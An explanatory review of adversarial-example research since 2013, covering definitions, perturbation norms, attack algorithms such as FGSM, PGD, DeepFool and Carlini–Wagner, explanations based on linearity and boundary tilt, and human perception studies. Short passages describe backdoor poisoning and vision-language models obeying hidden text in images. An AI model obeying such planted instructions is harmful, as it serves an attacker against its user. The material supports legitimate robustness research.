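# Adversarial examples in deep neural networks since 2013: imperceptible perturbations, transfer between models, and attacks on multimodal models

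## What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the familiar cases, someone takes a photograph that an image-recognition network labels correctly and changes the brightness of its pixels by amounts too small to see, and the network then labels it differently. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered a batch of photographs this way to fool AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, which labelled every altered picture "ostrich".

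Simpler classifiers have the same weakness. It drew attention in deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of simple computations, because those networks had only recently become accurate. Goodfellow recalled in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that machine learning reached roughly human-level scores on several benchmarks around 2013. Before that, models usually made mistakes anyway, so few researchers cared about another way to cause them.

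### Images, classifiers and gradients

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 pixels and so 784 numbers. A colour image needs three numbers per pixel. Files store each number as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. The list is a vector, written x, and can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

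A classifier f is a function that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed set. The labels are ten digits for MNIST and a thousand kinds of object for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A neural network typically computes a probability for each label and returns the most likely one. Its loss measures how badly it does on a given input. The loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3.

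Training uses gradients to lower the loss by adjusting the network's weights (its internal numbers), while an attacker uses them to raise the loss by adjusting the image instead. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one entry for each pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. For example, suppose the gradient at a three-pixel image x = (0.20, 0.50, 0.90) is (2, −1, 0.5). Brightening the first pixel by 0.03 adds about 0.06 to the loss, and darkening the second by 0.04 adds about 0.04 more.

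Those two changes turn x into x′ = (0.23, 0.46, 0.90). The perturbation is the difference between the altered input and the original, here (0.03, −0.04, 0), and a norm measures its size. The L2 norm is its straight-line length, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. The L∞ norm ("L-infinity", or max norm) is the largest single change, ignoring sign, which is 0.04 here.

The L∞ and L2 norms of a perturbation can differ a great deal. Changing all 784 values of an MNIST digit by 0.04 gives an L∞ norm of 0.04 and an L2 norm of 1.12, while turning a single black pixel white gives 1 for both. A limit on the L∞ norm therefore lets an attacker change every pixel, but only slightly, which, as Goodfellow explains, prevents the attacker from erasing a pen stroke or drawing a new one. The limit on the perturbation is called the budget, ε. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, each pixel value can change by at most 8 of its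 255 steps, or about 3% of the brightness range.

### The definition

Take a classifier f, an image x with true label y that f gets right, and a budget ε. An altered image x′ is an adversarial example if

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,  O(x′) = y  and  f(x′) ≠ y,

where O(x′) is the true label of the altered image, the one a careful person would give it. Apart from notation these are the conditions in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, which also requires y to be a real class and not "none of these".

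An untargeted attack succeeds if the model's output is wrong in any way, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model returns a label t that the attacker chose beforehand, so f(x′) = t. Goodfellow gives the example of a door with face recognition, where an intruder has to be mistaken for somebody with access rather than for a random stranger. On ImageNet, an untargeted attacker has 999 acceptable outcomes and a targeted attacker has one. *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by Biggio and Roli (2017), instead calls these attacks "error-generic" and "error-specific", and reserves "targeted" for attacks on particular users or samples.

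Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. In the black-box setting, the attacker can at most send inputs and see outputs. Papers use "black-box" loosely, and Goodfellow asks researchers to specify whether the attacker can send queries at all and whether they see probabilities or only the winning label. Biggio and Roli add that every attacker knows something about the target. Someone attacking an animal classifier, for example, knows that its inputs are pixels and its training data were pictures of animals. Such an attacker can train or borrow a surrogate model that they can inspect, build adversarial examples on it, and try them on the target. This works to the extent that the examples have transferability, the tendency of an example built on one model to fool another.

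Some researchers don't require the change to be small. Goodfellow prefers a broader definition that covers any input an attacker designs to make a model err, whether or not it began as a clean image and whether or not the attempt succeeds. He points out that if only successes counted, every model's error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) also adopt this broad sense in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They looked for a real product whose attackers would need an undetectable change but found no compelling example, since someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign, for instance, can knock the sign over.

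Most experiments impose a small perturbation budget because, according to Goodfellow, it makes attacks cheap to grade. Nobody can pay people to label every image an attack tries, so experimenters assume that any image close enough to a labelled one has the same label.

### When a person would change the label too

In practice, experimenters drop the condition O(x′) = y and assume that any change within the budget satisfies it. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that this assumption can fail. They altered MNIST digits, within budgets common in other research, until people read a different digit. For each original, they found the closest image of another digit, using small shifts and rotations to align the two, and used the difference between them to build the altered version. In one case,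 changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. With an L∞ budget of 0.4, people changed their label for 37% of the images produced by this automated method and 88% of those the researchers made by hand.

The researchers then tested the pictures on a network with a mathematical guarantee: for 87% of test digits, no perturbation within the same budget could change its correct label. The guarantee held, so the network often kept its original label where people now saw a different digit. Its labels matched people's on 60% of the automated pictures and 12% of the handmade ones. Without a reference judgement, this network appears very robust, and a network that correctly labelled the new 5 would be counted as fooled.

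A better distance measure would not remove the difficulty. In Goodfellow's comparison of MNIST digits, a real 4 and a real 9 are only 2.83 apart in L2 norm, while a 4 and a noisy copy of itself are 4.8 apart. A distance that always put images of the same class nearer than images of different classes would let anyone classify an image by copying the label of its nearest neighbour, so, as Tramèr and colleagues prove, constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the original task. MNIST is an extreme case, because its pixels are nearly all black or white and a budget of 0.4 is more than ten times 8/255. The assumption that the label stays the same is much safer for a photograph perturbed by at most 8/255.

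The definition also depends on whose judgement counts. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) includes an "oracle" in the definition, often a group of human annotators. Goodfellow objects that people also suffer from optical illusions and only approximate the right answer. This matters in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), which describes an attempt to mislead people as well as machines. If human answers defined the truth, nobody could fool a human, so the paper uses the label that people gave to the clean image as its reference.

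### Neighbouring failures

Random noise is much weaker than an adversarial perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to MNIST digits that they were hardly readable, and a classifier still got 51% right. With adversarial perturbations about a sixteenth as large, the network under attack got none right. The effects of random changes on the loss mostly cancel out, whereas an attacker chooses each change to push the loss in the same direction.

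Fooling images, or "rubbish class" examples, are images that look meaningless to a person but that a network classifies as a familiar object. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) generated them by repeatedly mutating images at random and keeping whichever the network scored highest for each label. Within 50 generations, this produced patterns like television static that a digit classifier identified as particular digits with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool this way. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence across the thousand ImageNet labels was about 22%, though its confidence passed 99% for 45 labels. When the researchers switched to a method that favours regular, repeating shapes, the median reached 88% in 5,000 generations. Some of these images included a recognisable feature of the object, such as red stitching on white for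 a baseball, but a person who did not already know the label would not have guessed it.

Small fooling images do not even have to be bred. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fed 10,000 samples of random noise to a digit network. In 98% of cases, the network gave a single digit more than half the probability. A fooling image has no true label to keep, so it does not meet the definition above, though many such images would meet the broad definition. A network that can only output one of ten digits also has no correct answer available, so the failure is its high confidence.

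Blur, bad lighting and odd camera angles also cause errors, but these errors are not adversarial unless someone chose the conditions to fool the model. Goodfellow photographed an apple inside a mesh bag, and a state-of-the-art vision system described it only as "material". He counts the picture as an adversarial example because he was looking for a setting that would fool the system, though the same error would be ordinary if someone had taken the picture without that aim.

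In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model itself is faulty. A backdoor attack is a form of poisoning in which the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger that the attacker planted during training, such as a mark that makes it classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. An adversarial example requires no access to training, because the attacker leaves the model unchanged and alters only its input.

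Readable instructions hidden in an image are a separate case. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and writes text, may read faint or tiny words in an image and follow them. The model reads the image correctly but wrongly treats the words as a command from its user. In a distantly related tactic, described by Biggio and Roli, spammers from 2005 on moved their messages into attached images so that text filters would miss them.

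### From spam filters to deep networks

Biggio and Roli date the start of this research to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed soon after by Lowd and Meek, studied how to evade linear spam filters. A linear filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights, and classifies the email as spam if the total is high. A spammer can lower the total by disguising the few words that raise it most and adding words typical of legitimate email, while keeping the message readable.

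By 2013 some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would resist evasion attacks. Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector. Biggio and Roli thought the attack was too crude because it suited linear classifiers.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues used the gradient instead in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first released in 2013). Their classifiers compute a score g(x) that is positive for malicious inputs. The attack starts from a malicious sample, repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that lowers g fastest, and moves the sample back whenever it goes beyond a fixed distance from the original. On MNIST, the attack made a linear classifier mistake a 3 for a 7, although the altered image barely resembled a 7.

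For PDF files, the classifiers counted keywords, which an attacker can easily add but not remove. Adding 5 to 10 keywords almost always defeated the linear classifier. Small neural networks were harder to evade at first, because their score is nearly flat far from the boundary between classes, so the gradient there gives an attacker little guidance. Adding a term to the attack that drew the sample towards known harmless files largely solved this problem. Attackers without access to the target did almost as well by using a surrogate trained on only 100 samples. Biggio and Roli call this the first experiment to show that adversarial examples transfer, though Biggio is describing his own work.

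According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group came to the subject while trying to see what a deep network had learned. The group searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label, and expected the object or its background to change visibly, but almost nothing did. Their December 2013 paper named these images "adversarial examples", a term that Goodfellow, a co-author, says he coined.

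Szegedy and colleagues reported that, for every network they studied and every image they tried, a numerical search found a barely visible perturbation that made the network misclassify the image. They also reported that a relatively large share of these adversarial examples fooled other networks, including networks with a different number of layers and networks trained on an entirely separate set of images.

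## How a small perturbation can change the output

### Searching for the smallest change

Szegedy and colleagues treated the search for an adversarial example as an optimisation problem. Given an image x with m pixel values between 0 and 1, and a label l that the attacker wants, they looked for the perturbation r that solves

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

The first condition makes the attack targeted, and the second keeps every pixel value within the range that a file can store. The problem is hard to solve as it stands, because the label stays the same until it suddenly changes, which gives the search nothing to follow. The researchers therefore replaced the condition on the label with the network's loss for label l, which varies smoothly, and minimised

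c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

over the same range of pixel values. The constant c sets the price of a large perturbation. If c is too high, the search stays close to the original image and the label never changes. If c is too low, the search reaches l with a needlessly large perturbation. So they tried different values of c to find the closest image that the network labelled l. For each value they ran box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that uses successive gradients to estimate how a function curves and keeps each variable within fixed limits. This would find the smallest possible perturbation if the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. A network's loss isn't convex, so even smaller perturbations may exist.

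"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, √(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²/n), where x is the original image, x′ is the altered image and n is the number of pixel values. For AlexNet, the average over 64 randomly chosen images was 0.0065, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps. Reducing the accuracy of a small network with two hidden layers to 0% on MNIST took a larger average distortion of 0.058, or about 15 steps.

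Random noise of similar size had almost no effect. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in the same network, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, five times the adversarial distortion, caused errors on 5% of images. Even at a standard deviation of 1, the full distance from black to white, a classifier kept 51% accuracy. A network can therefore be stable in nearly every direction even though a tiny step in a few directions changes the label.

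### How much a network can stretch a perturbation

A change to the input can grow as it passes through each layer. To limit how much, Szegedy and colleagues computed an upper bound on each layer's Lipschitz constant, which is the most that the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. If φₖ is the function that layer k computes, the constant Lₖ satisfies

‖φₖ(x + r) − φₖ(x)‖ ≤ Lₖ‖r‖

for every x and r. Many layers multiply their input by a matrix of weights and then set negative values to zero. The second operation never increases a distance, so Lₖ is at most the matrix's largest singular value, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. The product of the layers' bounds is a bound for the whole network.

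The bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for AlexNet's five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for its three fully connected layers. Their product, ignoring the normalisation layers in between, is about 790,000. This bound allows a perturbation of length 0.001 to move the output by up to 790.

As Szegedy and colleagues point out, a large bound like this one does not imply that adversarial examples exist, although a small bound would rule them out. To reach the bound, a perturbation would have to lie in the direction that the first layer stretches most, come out in the direction that the second layer stretches most, and so on through all eight layers, but nothing makes those directions line up.

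Suppose a network's highest score exceeds the next by g, and L is an upper bound on how much the network can amplify a perturbation. Changing the label requires moving the output vector by at least g/√2, so no perturbation shorter than g/(√2·L) can do it. With g = 10 and AlexNet's bound of L = 790,000, this guarantee covers only perturbations shorter than 0.00001, far less than one brightness step in a single pixel value. The bound is therefore too loose to rule out even the smallest change to an image. As the researchers acknowledge, it also doesn't explain why the same perturbation can fool separately trained networks.

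### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues offered a simpler explanation a year later, starting from the precision of digital images. A file with 8 bits per pixel value discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier's output should not change when every pixel value changes by less than that.

Suppose the classifier computes its score as a weighted sum of the n pixel values, w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Adding a perturbation η changes the score by w·η, whatever the image. With an L∞ budget of ε, the attacker gets the largest increase from η = ε sign(w), which raises each pixel value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers each one that has a negative weight by ε. Each pixel value then adds ε|wᵢ| to the score, for a total of εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. For fixed ε and m, this total grows in proportion to n, so in a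 large enough image, changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the score.

The argument applies to deep networks only if they behave roughly like weighted sums. Goodfellow and colleagues think they do, because engineers design them that way to make training easier. A rectified linear unit, for example, returns a positive input unchanged and returns zero otherwise. Sigmoid units have a curved response, but engineers tune them to operate mostly where the curve is nearly straight.

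A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has n = 150,528 values. If every weight has the same magnitude m and the budget is ε = 8/255, the aligned perturbation shifts the score by εmn, or about 4,700m. If the attacker chooses the signs at random, most of the contributions cancel and the shift is typically about εm√n, or 12m. The aligned shift is therefore larger by a factor of √n, about 388. Both perturbations change every pixel value by the same amount, so they have the same L∞ and L2 norms and differ only in their signs. To match the aligned perturbation, random changes would have to be about twelve times as large as the whole brightness range. For an MNIST digit, the ratio is only 28, but random noise is still a poor attack.

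### The fast gradient sign method

A network's loss J is not a weighted sum of the pixel values, but close to a given image it is approximately one:

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η·∇J(x).

The gradient ∇J(x) takes the place of the weights, so the best perturbation under this approximation is

η = ε sign(∇J(x)).

This is the fast gradient sign method. For the three-pixel image used earlier, whose gradient is (2, −1, 0.5), a budget of 0.04 gives the perturbation (0.04, −0.04, 0.04), and the approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 0.04 × 3.5 = 0.14. The method uses only the sign of each gradient entry, because an L∞ budget limits each pixel value separately and so allows all of them to change by the full 0.04. It needs only one gradient per image, whereas L-BFGS needs many.

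Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 on MNIST to raise the error rate of a softmax classifier, which is linear up to its final conversion into probabilities, to 99.9%. At the same ε, a maxout network, whose units each return the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On a rescaled version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, ε = 0.1 produced an error rate of 87%. In their best-known example, they changed the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, gave to a photograph of a panda, using ε = 0.007. This is the size of the smallest step an 8-bit file can record, after GoogLeNet converts the image to real numbers.

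The MNIST budget is much larger, at about 64 of the 255 brightness steps, and the changes are easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because people can still read the digits. But with changes this large, the high error rates on MNIST do not test the argument's initial premise about precision. The panda example does test it, but it is a single image.

### Stronger attacks

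The fast gradient sign method relies on the linear approximation across the whole budget. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), by Kurakin and colleagues, describes a way to rely on it only for short distances. Their basic iterative method takes many small steps of size α and computes a new gradient after each:

x₀ = x,  xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α sign(∇J(xₖ))).

If a pixel value has moved more than ε from the original, the Clip operation resets it to the nearest allowed value. For a budget of 8 brightness steps, the researchers' rule gives ten iterations, enough to reach the edge of the budget without making experiments too slow. Biggio and colleagues' 2013 attack on PDF and digit classifiers had a similar structure.

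Projected gradient descent, the version that Madry and colleagues introduced, is named after projection, which means replacing a point outside a region with the nearest point inside it. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016), which describes a software collection of standard attacks, reports that Madry and colleagues considered the basic iterative method to be essentially the same algorithm. They added restarts of the search from many points within the budget. A single search may stop at a point where no small step raises the loss, even though a much higher loss is possible elsewhere, and restarts make the attack less likely to fail for this reason.

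DeepFool looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, without a fixed budget. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, begin with a linear classifier of two classes, f(x) = w·x + b, whose boundary is the flat surface where f is zero. The shortest route to that surface is

r = −f(x)w/‖w‖².

If w = (3, 4) and f(x) = 0.5, for instance, then r = (−0.06, −0.08), which has length 0.1. For a network with many classes, DeepFool approximates the boundary with each other class by a flat surface, moves to the nearest one, and repeats from there until the label changes. This usually takes fewer than three iterations. The method is untargeted and is not guaranteed to find the shortest perturbation.

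On GoogLeNet, DeepFool's perturbations had an average L2 norm about 1/500 that of the image, roughly 25 times smaller than those of the fast gradient sign method. This comparison slightly favors DeepFool, because the fast gradient sign method limits the L∞ norm rather than the L2 norm. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the two methods by L∞ norm on MNIST and CIFAR-10, DeepFool's perturbations were still two to three times smaller. DeepFool also produced slightly smaller perturbations than L-BFGS and was faster, taking about a second per image on one CIFAR-10 network, compared with more than 50 seconds for L-BFGS.

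Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to the targeted problem that Szegedy's group had posed, but changed what the search minimises. A classifier's last step, the softmax, turns a list of scores called logits into probabilities. When a network is confident in the original label, the target's probability is almost zero and barely responds to changes in the image. For one objective based on probabilities, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the clean image and 2⁻¹ at the adversarial example. A constant c large enough to get the search moving is then far too large later on, and the search stops caring about the size of the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner used the logits instead. For a target label t, they minimised

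‖δ‖₂² + c·max(max{Zᵢ : i ≠ t} − Zₜ, −κ),

where δ is the perturbation and Zᵢ is the logit for label i. The second term falls as the target's logit catches up with the highest of the others. With κ = 0 it stops falling once the target has caught up, and a higher κ asks the target to win by a margin.

They also wrote each pixel value as ½(tanh(v) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any v, so the search could vary v freely and always produce a valid image. They used binary search to find the smallest c that worked. On Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, their untargeted perturbations had an average L2 norm of 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool.

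Carlini and Wagner also built an L∞ version of their attack and compared it with the two gradient sign methods on 1,000 ImageNet images. They searched for the smallest perturbation limit at which each attack worked. The table gives the average L∞ norm of the successful perturbations, followed by the success rate.

| Attack on Inception v3 | Any wrong label | Random target | Hardest target tried |
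|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 0.004, 100% | 0.064, 2% | 0% |
| Iterated gradient sign | 0.004, 100% | 0.01, 99% | 0.03, 98% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.004, 100% | 0.006, 100% | 0.01, 100% |

A perturbation with an L∞ norm of 0.004 changes each pixel value by at most about one brightness level out of 256. At that size, a single step along the signs of the gradient was enough to make the network misclassify images. This single-step attack rarely produced a label chosen by the attacker, even when much larger perturbations were allowed. Attacks that took many steps and adjusted their direction as they went nearly always succeeded at this.

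### Is linearity the cause?

The success of a linear attack that needs little computation is evidence that networks are roughly linear near real images, but it does not show that this linearity is why adversarial examples exist.

Goodfellow's group was arguing against an earlier suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples might be extremely rare yet lie close to every image, just as rational numbers lie arbitrarily close to every real number. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrate this suggestion with a classifier meant to tell positive numbers from negative ones that gets every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random is almost certain to be irrational, so the classifier would pass any random test despite making errors arbitrarily close to every number. It is hard to explain why a network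 would learn such a strange rule.

The evidence suggests that adversarial examples occupy continuous regions rather than scattered pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an MNIST image of a 4 along the direction given by the fast gradient sign method. The logits changed in nearly straight segments, and the wrong labels covered long, unbroken stretches of the line. They also tested an ensemble of twelve networks, because if adversarial examples came from the quirks of individual networks, those quirks should cancel out in a vote. The ensemble still misclassified 91.1% of adversarial examples made for the whole ensemble. By contrast, a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near particular points and so is far from linear, misclassified 55.4% of adversarial examples, with an average confidence of only 1.2% in its mistakes.

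Carlini and Wagner later found that the target class's logit rises almost linearly along the path from a clean image to its adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. This is good support for local linearity, though the path is short. Linearity alone does not explain why the slope is steep enough for an invisible change to alter the output.

Tanay and Griffin dispute this step of the argument. They note that the shift εmn and the score w·x that the attacker has to overcome both grow with the number of pixel values. If they grow at the same rate, a larger image is no easier to attack. To test this, they enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, added a little noise, and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of digits required an average change per pixel of about 0.16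 at both sizes, although the larger images had more than 50 times as many pixels.

They also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half and weight all the pixels on the right equally. To change its answer, an attacker must turn the right half from black to at least mid-grey, a change of 0.5 per pixel regardless of image size. A person would also hesitate between the classes when the right half is mid-grey.

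These examples show that linearity and high dimension are not enough for a small perturbation to change the output. Dimension can still matter, depending on how the weights relate to the images. In the enlarged digits, the weights follow the broad shapes of a 3 and a 7, so the score and the attacker's shift both grow in proportion to n. If the signs of the weights were unrelated to the image, the score would typically grow only with √n, and the attacker's shift would outgrow it, as Goodfellow and colleagues claim.

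Tanay and Griffin argue that adversarial examples arise when the boundary between classes tilts until it lies very close to the data. Real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Suppose two classes are centred at +1 and −1 along one direction and do not vary along a second. A boundary at right angles to the first direction is at distance 1 from each centre. Tilting it by 80° towards the second direction leaves every label unchanged, because all the data lie on one line, but reduces the distance to cos 80°, or 0.17. At 89° it is 0.017. If the data vary slightly along the second direction, almost no labels change. In one of their calculations, the variance in the second direction is a millionth of that in the first, and increasing the tilt from 9° to 81° changes the labels of only 0.2% of images.

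Overfitting can cause this kind of tilt. When Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images in their black-and-white problem with pure noise, a classifier trained without regularisation (a penalty that discourages fitting every detail) tilted by about 87° to fit the noise images. Barely visible, noise-like perturbations then fooled it, even though it was linear. With regularisation, the tilt was about 3° and the adversarial examples were very weak. The effect was even more extreme after a common preprocessing step for MNIST that rescales every direction of variation to the same size. The resulting classifier had a test error of 1.5%, but a perturbation of about 10⁻¹⁸ could change its output.

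Heavy tilting can explain how a classifier comes to have weights that look like noise and have little to do with the shapes in the image. With such weights, many small changes add up to a large one, so the linear argument still explains why the classifier is fragile.

The argument is weaker for deep networks than for linear classifiers. Tanay and Griffin suggest that deep networks overfit in a similar way, but their main evidence is that the perturbations that fool them look similarly noisy. They also argue that ordinary linear classifiers on MNIST need much more visible perturbations than GoogLeNet does on ImageNet, but this comparison changes the data as well as the model. In the MNIST experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, a lightly regularised linear classifier needed an average distortion of 0.062 and a network with two hidden layers needed 0.058, so depth made little difference. Stronger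 regularisation of the linear classifier raised the distortion to 0.14, as the tilting explanation predicts, but also raised its test error from 7.4% to 20%. Overfitting also does not easily explain why separately trained networks make the same mistakes.

Later work has developed the idea that the decision boundary lies too close to the data, but has not settled how it ends up there. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, includes the hypothesis that images stop influencing training once the network classifies them correctly, which can leave them near the boundary. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that training on adversarial examples removes the boundary's tilt.

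## What "imperceptible" means and how it is measured

Papers on adversarial examples use "imperceptible" for three different claims. The strictest is that the change is smaller than an image file can record. A weaker claim is that someone comparing the altered image with the original cannot tell them apart. The weakest is that a person would still see the same object. Writers often conflate them. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (Borji and Lin, 2019) describes the interesting adversarial examples as those that confuse a model but not a human, and equates this with an imperceptible change. But a change can be easy to see without confusing a human, as with a sticker on a stop sign.

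Saving an 8-bit image rounds each pixel value to a whole brightness level, which removes any change of less than half a level. A perturbation that small works only if the attacker can feed unrounded values directly into the network. The perturbation in the panda example is close to this limit, and *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed et al.) describes it as too small for an ordinary PNG file to store.

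Gilmer and colleagues prefer the word "indistinguishable" for a change that a viewer cannot find, because it makes the comparison with the original explicit. Whether someone finds the change depends on the viewer as well as the image, including how long they look and whether they have a reason to look for differences. Someone flipping between two versions on one screen will notice changes that someone seeing only the altered version would miss.

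People can still recognise an object well after the changes to it become obvious. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) reports an online study of 349 people, many of whom looked at MNIST digits in which an attack had turned chosen pixels fully on. When the attack changed at most 112 of the 784 pixels (14.29%), people recognised 95% of the images as digits and labelled 90% correctly. They did only slightly better on unaltered digits.

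### What a norm budget measures

Most experiments use a limit on the perturbation's norm in place of human judgement. An L∞ limit of 1/255 lets a mid-grey value of 128 become anything from 127 to 129. At 8/255 the range is 120 to 136, and at 16/255 it is 112 to 144, so two neighbouring pixels that both started at 128 can end up 32 levels apart.

A one-level change is invisible on an ordinary screen. At 8/255, most photographs look untouched at a glance, though a careful viewer may find a faint grain in smooth areas. At 16/255, the grain is often visible even without the original for comparison. These descriptions are rough because the same budget looks different on different pictures. A pattern that disappears in grass or gravel stands out against a clear sky. Elsayed and colleagues also noticed that their attacks used dark regions, where a small change in pixel values can look larger.

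A norm can also be large when hardly anyone would notice the change. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of moving a whole image by one pixel. Suppose a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels is black on the left and white on the right. The shift turns one column from white to black, which changes 672 values by the full brightness range. The L∞ norm of this change is 1, the largest possible, and the L2 norm is √672, about 26. Noise that changes every value in the image by 8/255 has an L2 norm of only about 12.

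Adjusting ε does not solve the problem, because at any given distance some images look almost the same as the original and others look badly damaged. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a demonstration of this by Wang and Bovik, in which several versions of a photograph are equally far from the original in L2 norm but look very different from one another.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) generalized this criticism in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*. The Lp norm of a perturbation δ is (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), which gives the L2 norm when p is 2 and approaches the L∞ norm as p grows. Earlier work had shown that two images can look alike without being close in any Lp norm. Sharif and colleagues argued that two images can also be close in norm and still look different. The altered MNIST digits described earlier, which people read as new digits, are an extreme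 case.

Several attacks make changes that are large in norm but look natural. The attack in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018) moves pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness. Online workers saw an altered image beside its original for two seconds and then chose the more realistic one. The 93 workers made 2,740 judgements and chose the altered image 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A similar test in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), with 598 workers and three seconds per pair, gave 47.6% for an attack that changes colours and 43.3% for one that changes textures. These tests measured realism, which is easier to achieve than invisibility. If an attack repaints a red car blue, both pictures look realistic even though anyone can tell them apart.

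### Distances based on perception

An obvious remedy is to replace the norm with a distance that matches what people see. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) provides some evidence that people judge similarity consistently. Twenty students and researchers picked the five images closest to a given image from up to 20 related ones. On average, their selections differed from one another by less than one image. A ranking by L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, differed from the average person's selection by more than one image.

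*Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks* (2018) proposes a distance that gives more weight to changes at pixels where people are more sensitive to them. On MNIST, an attack designed to keep this distance low averaged 44.78, compared with 80.34 for the worst of the older attacks. This is weak evidence that the distance matches human perception, because an attack should do well on the measure it was designed to keep low.

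LPIPS, now a common choice, passes both images through a trained neural network and compares their activations. A lower score means the images are more alike. Researchers were already using distances between network features to approximate perceptual distance in 2014. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that year that adversarial examples pose a difficulty for this approach, because they look the same as the originals to a person but very different to a network. LPIPS can therefore be a better guide than a norm on ordinary distortions and still be unreliable on images optimised against a similar network.

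### Do small perturbations affect people?

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations made for networks also mislead people. They rejected invisibility as part of the definition of an adversarial example, because a perturbation that changes how a person classifies an image also changes what that person perceives.

"Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans" (2018) tested perturbed images on 38 people. Each perturbation was built to fool ten ImageNet networks at once, each with an added layer that imitates how the eye blurs the edges of its view. The perturbations were limited to 32 brightness levels, a size chosen to be noticeable but too small to change which object a person would see, given time to look. In each session, participants sorted images into two classes, such as cats and dogs. Each image appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by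 a series of high-contrast patterns that interrupted further visual processing.

Some images were clean and others had a perturbation towards the other class. As a control, the researchers flipped some perturbations upside down before adding them. Flipping preserves a perturbation's size, but the flipped versions changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, whereas the unflipped attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time. If people made mistakes only because the perturbation degraded the image, the flipped versions should have caused about as many.

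The flipped control harmed accuracy less than the adversarial perturbation did. In the cat and dog sessions, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on adversarial images than on clean ones, and 22 of 35 were less accurate on adversarial images than on the flipped control. The researchers also showed people images that belonged to neither class, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", and made them choose between cat and dog. People chose the attacker's class more often than chance in all three pairs of classes in the study.

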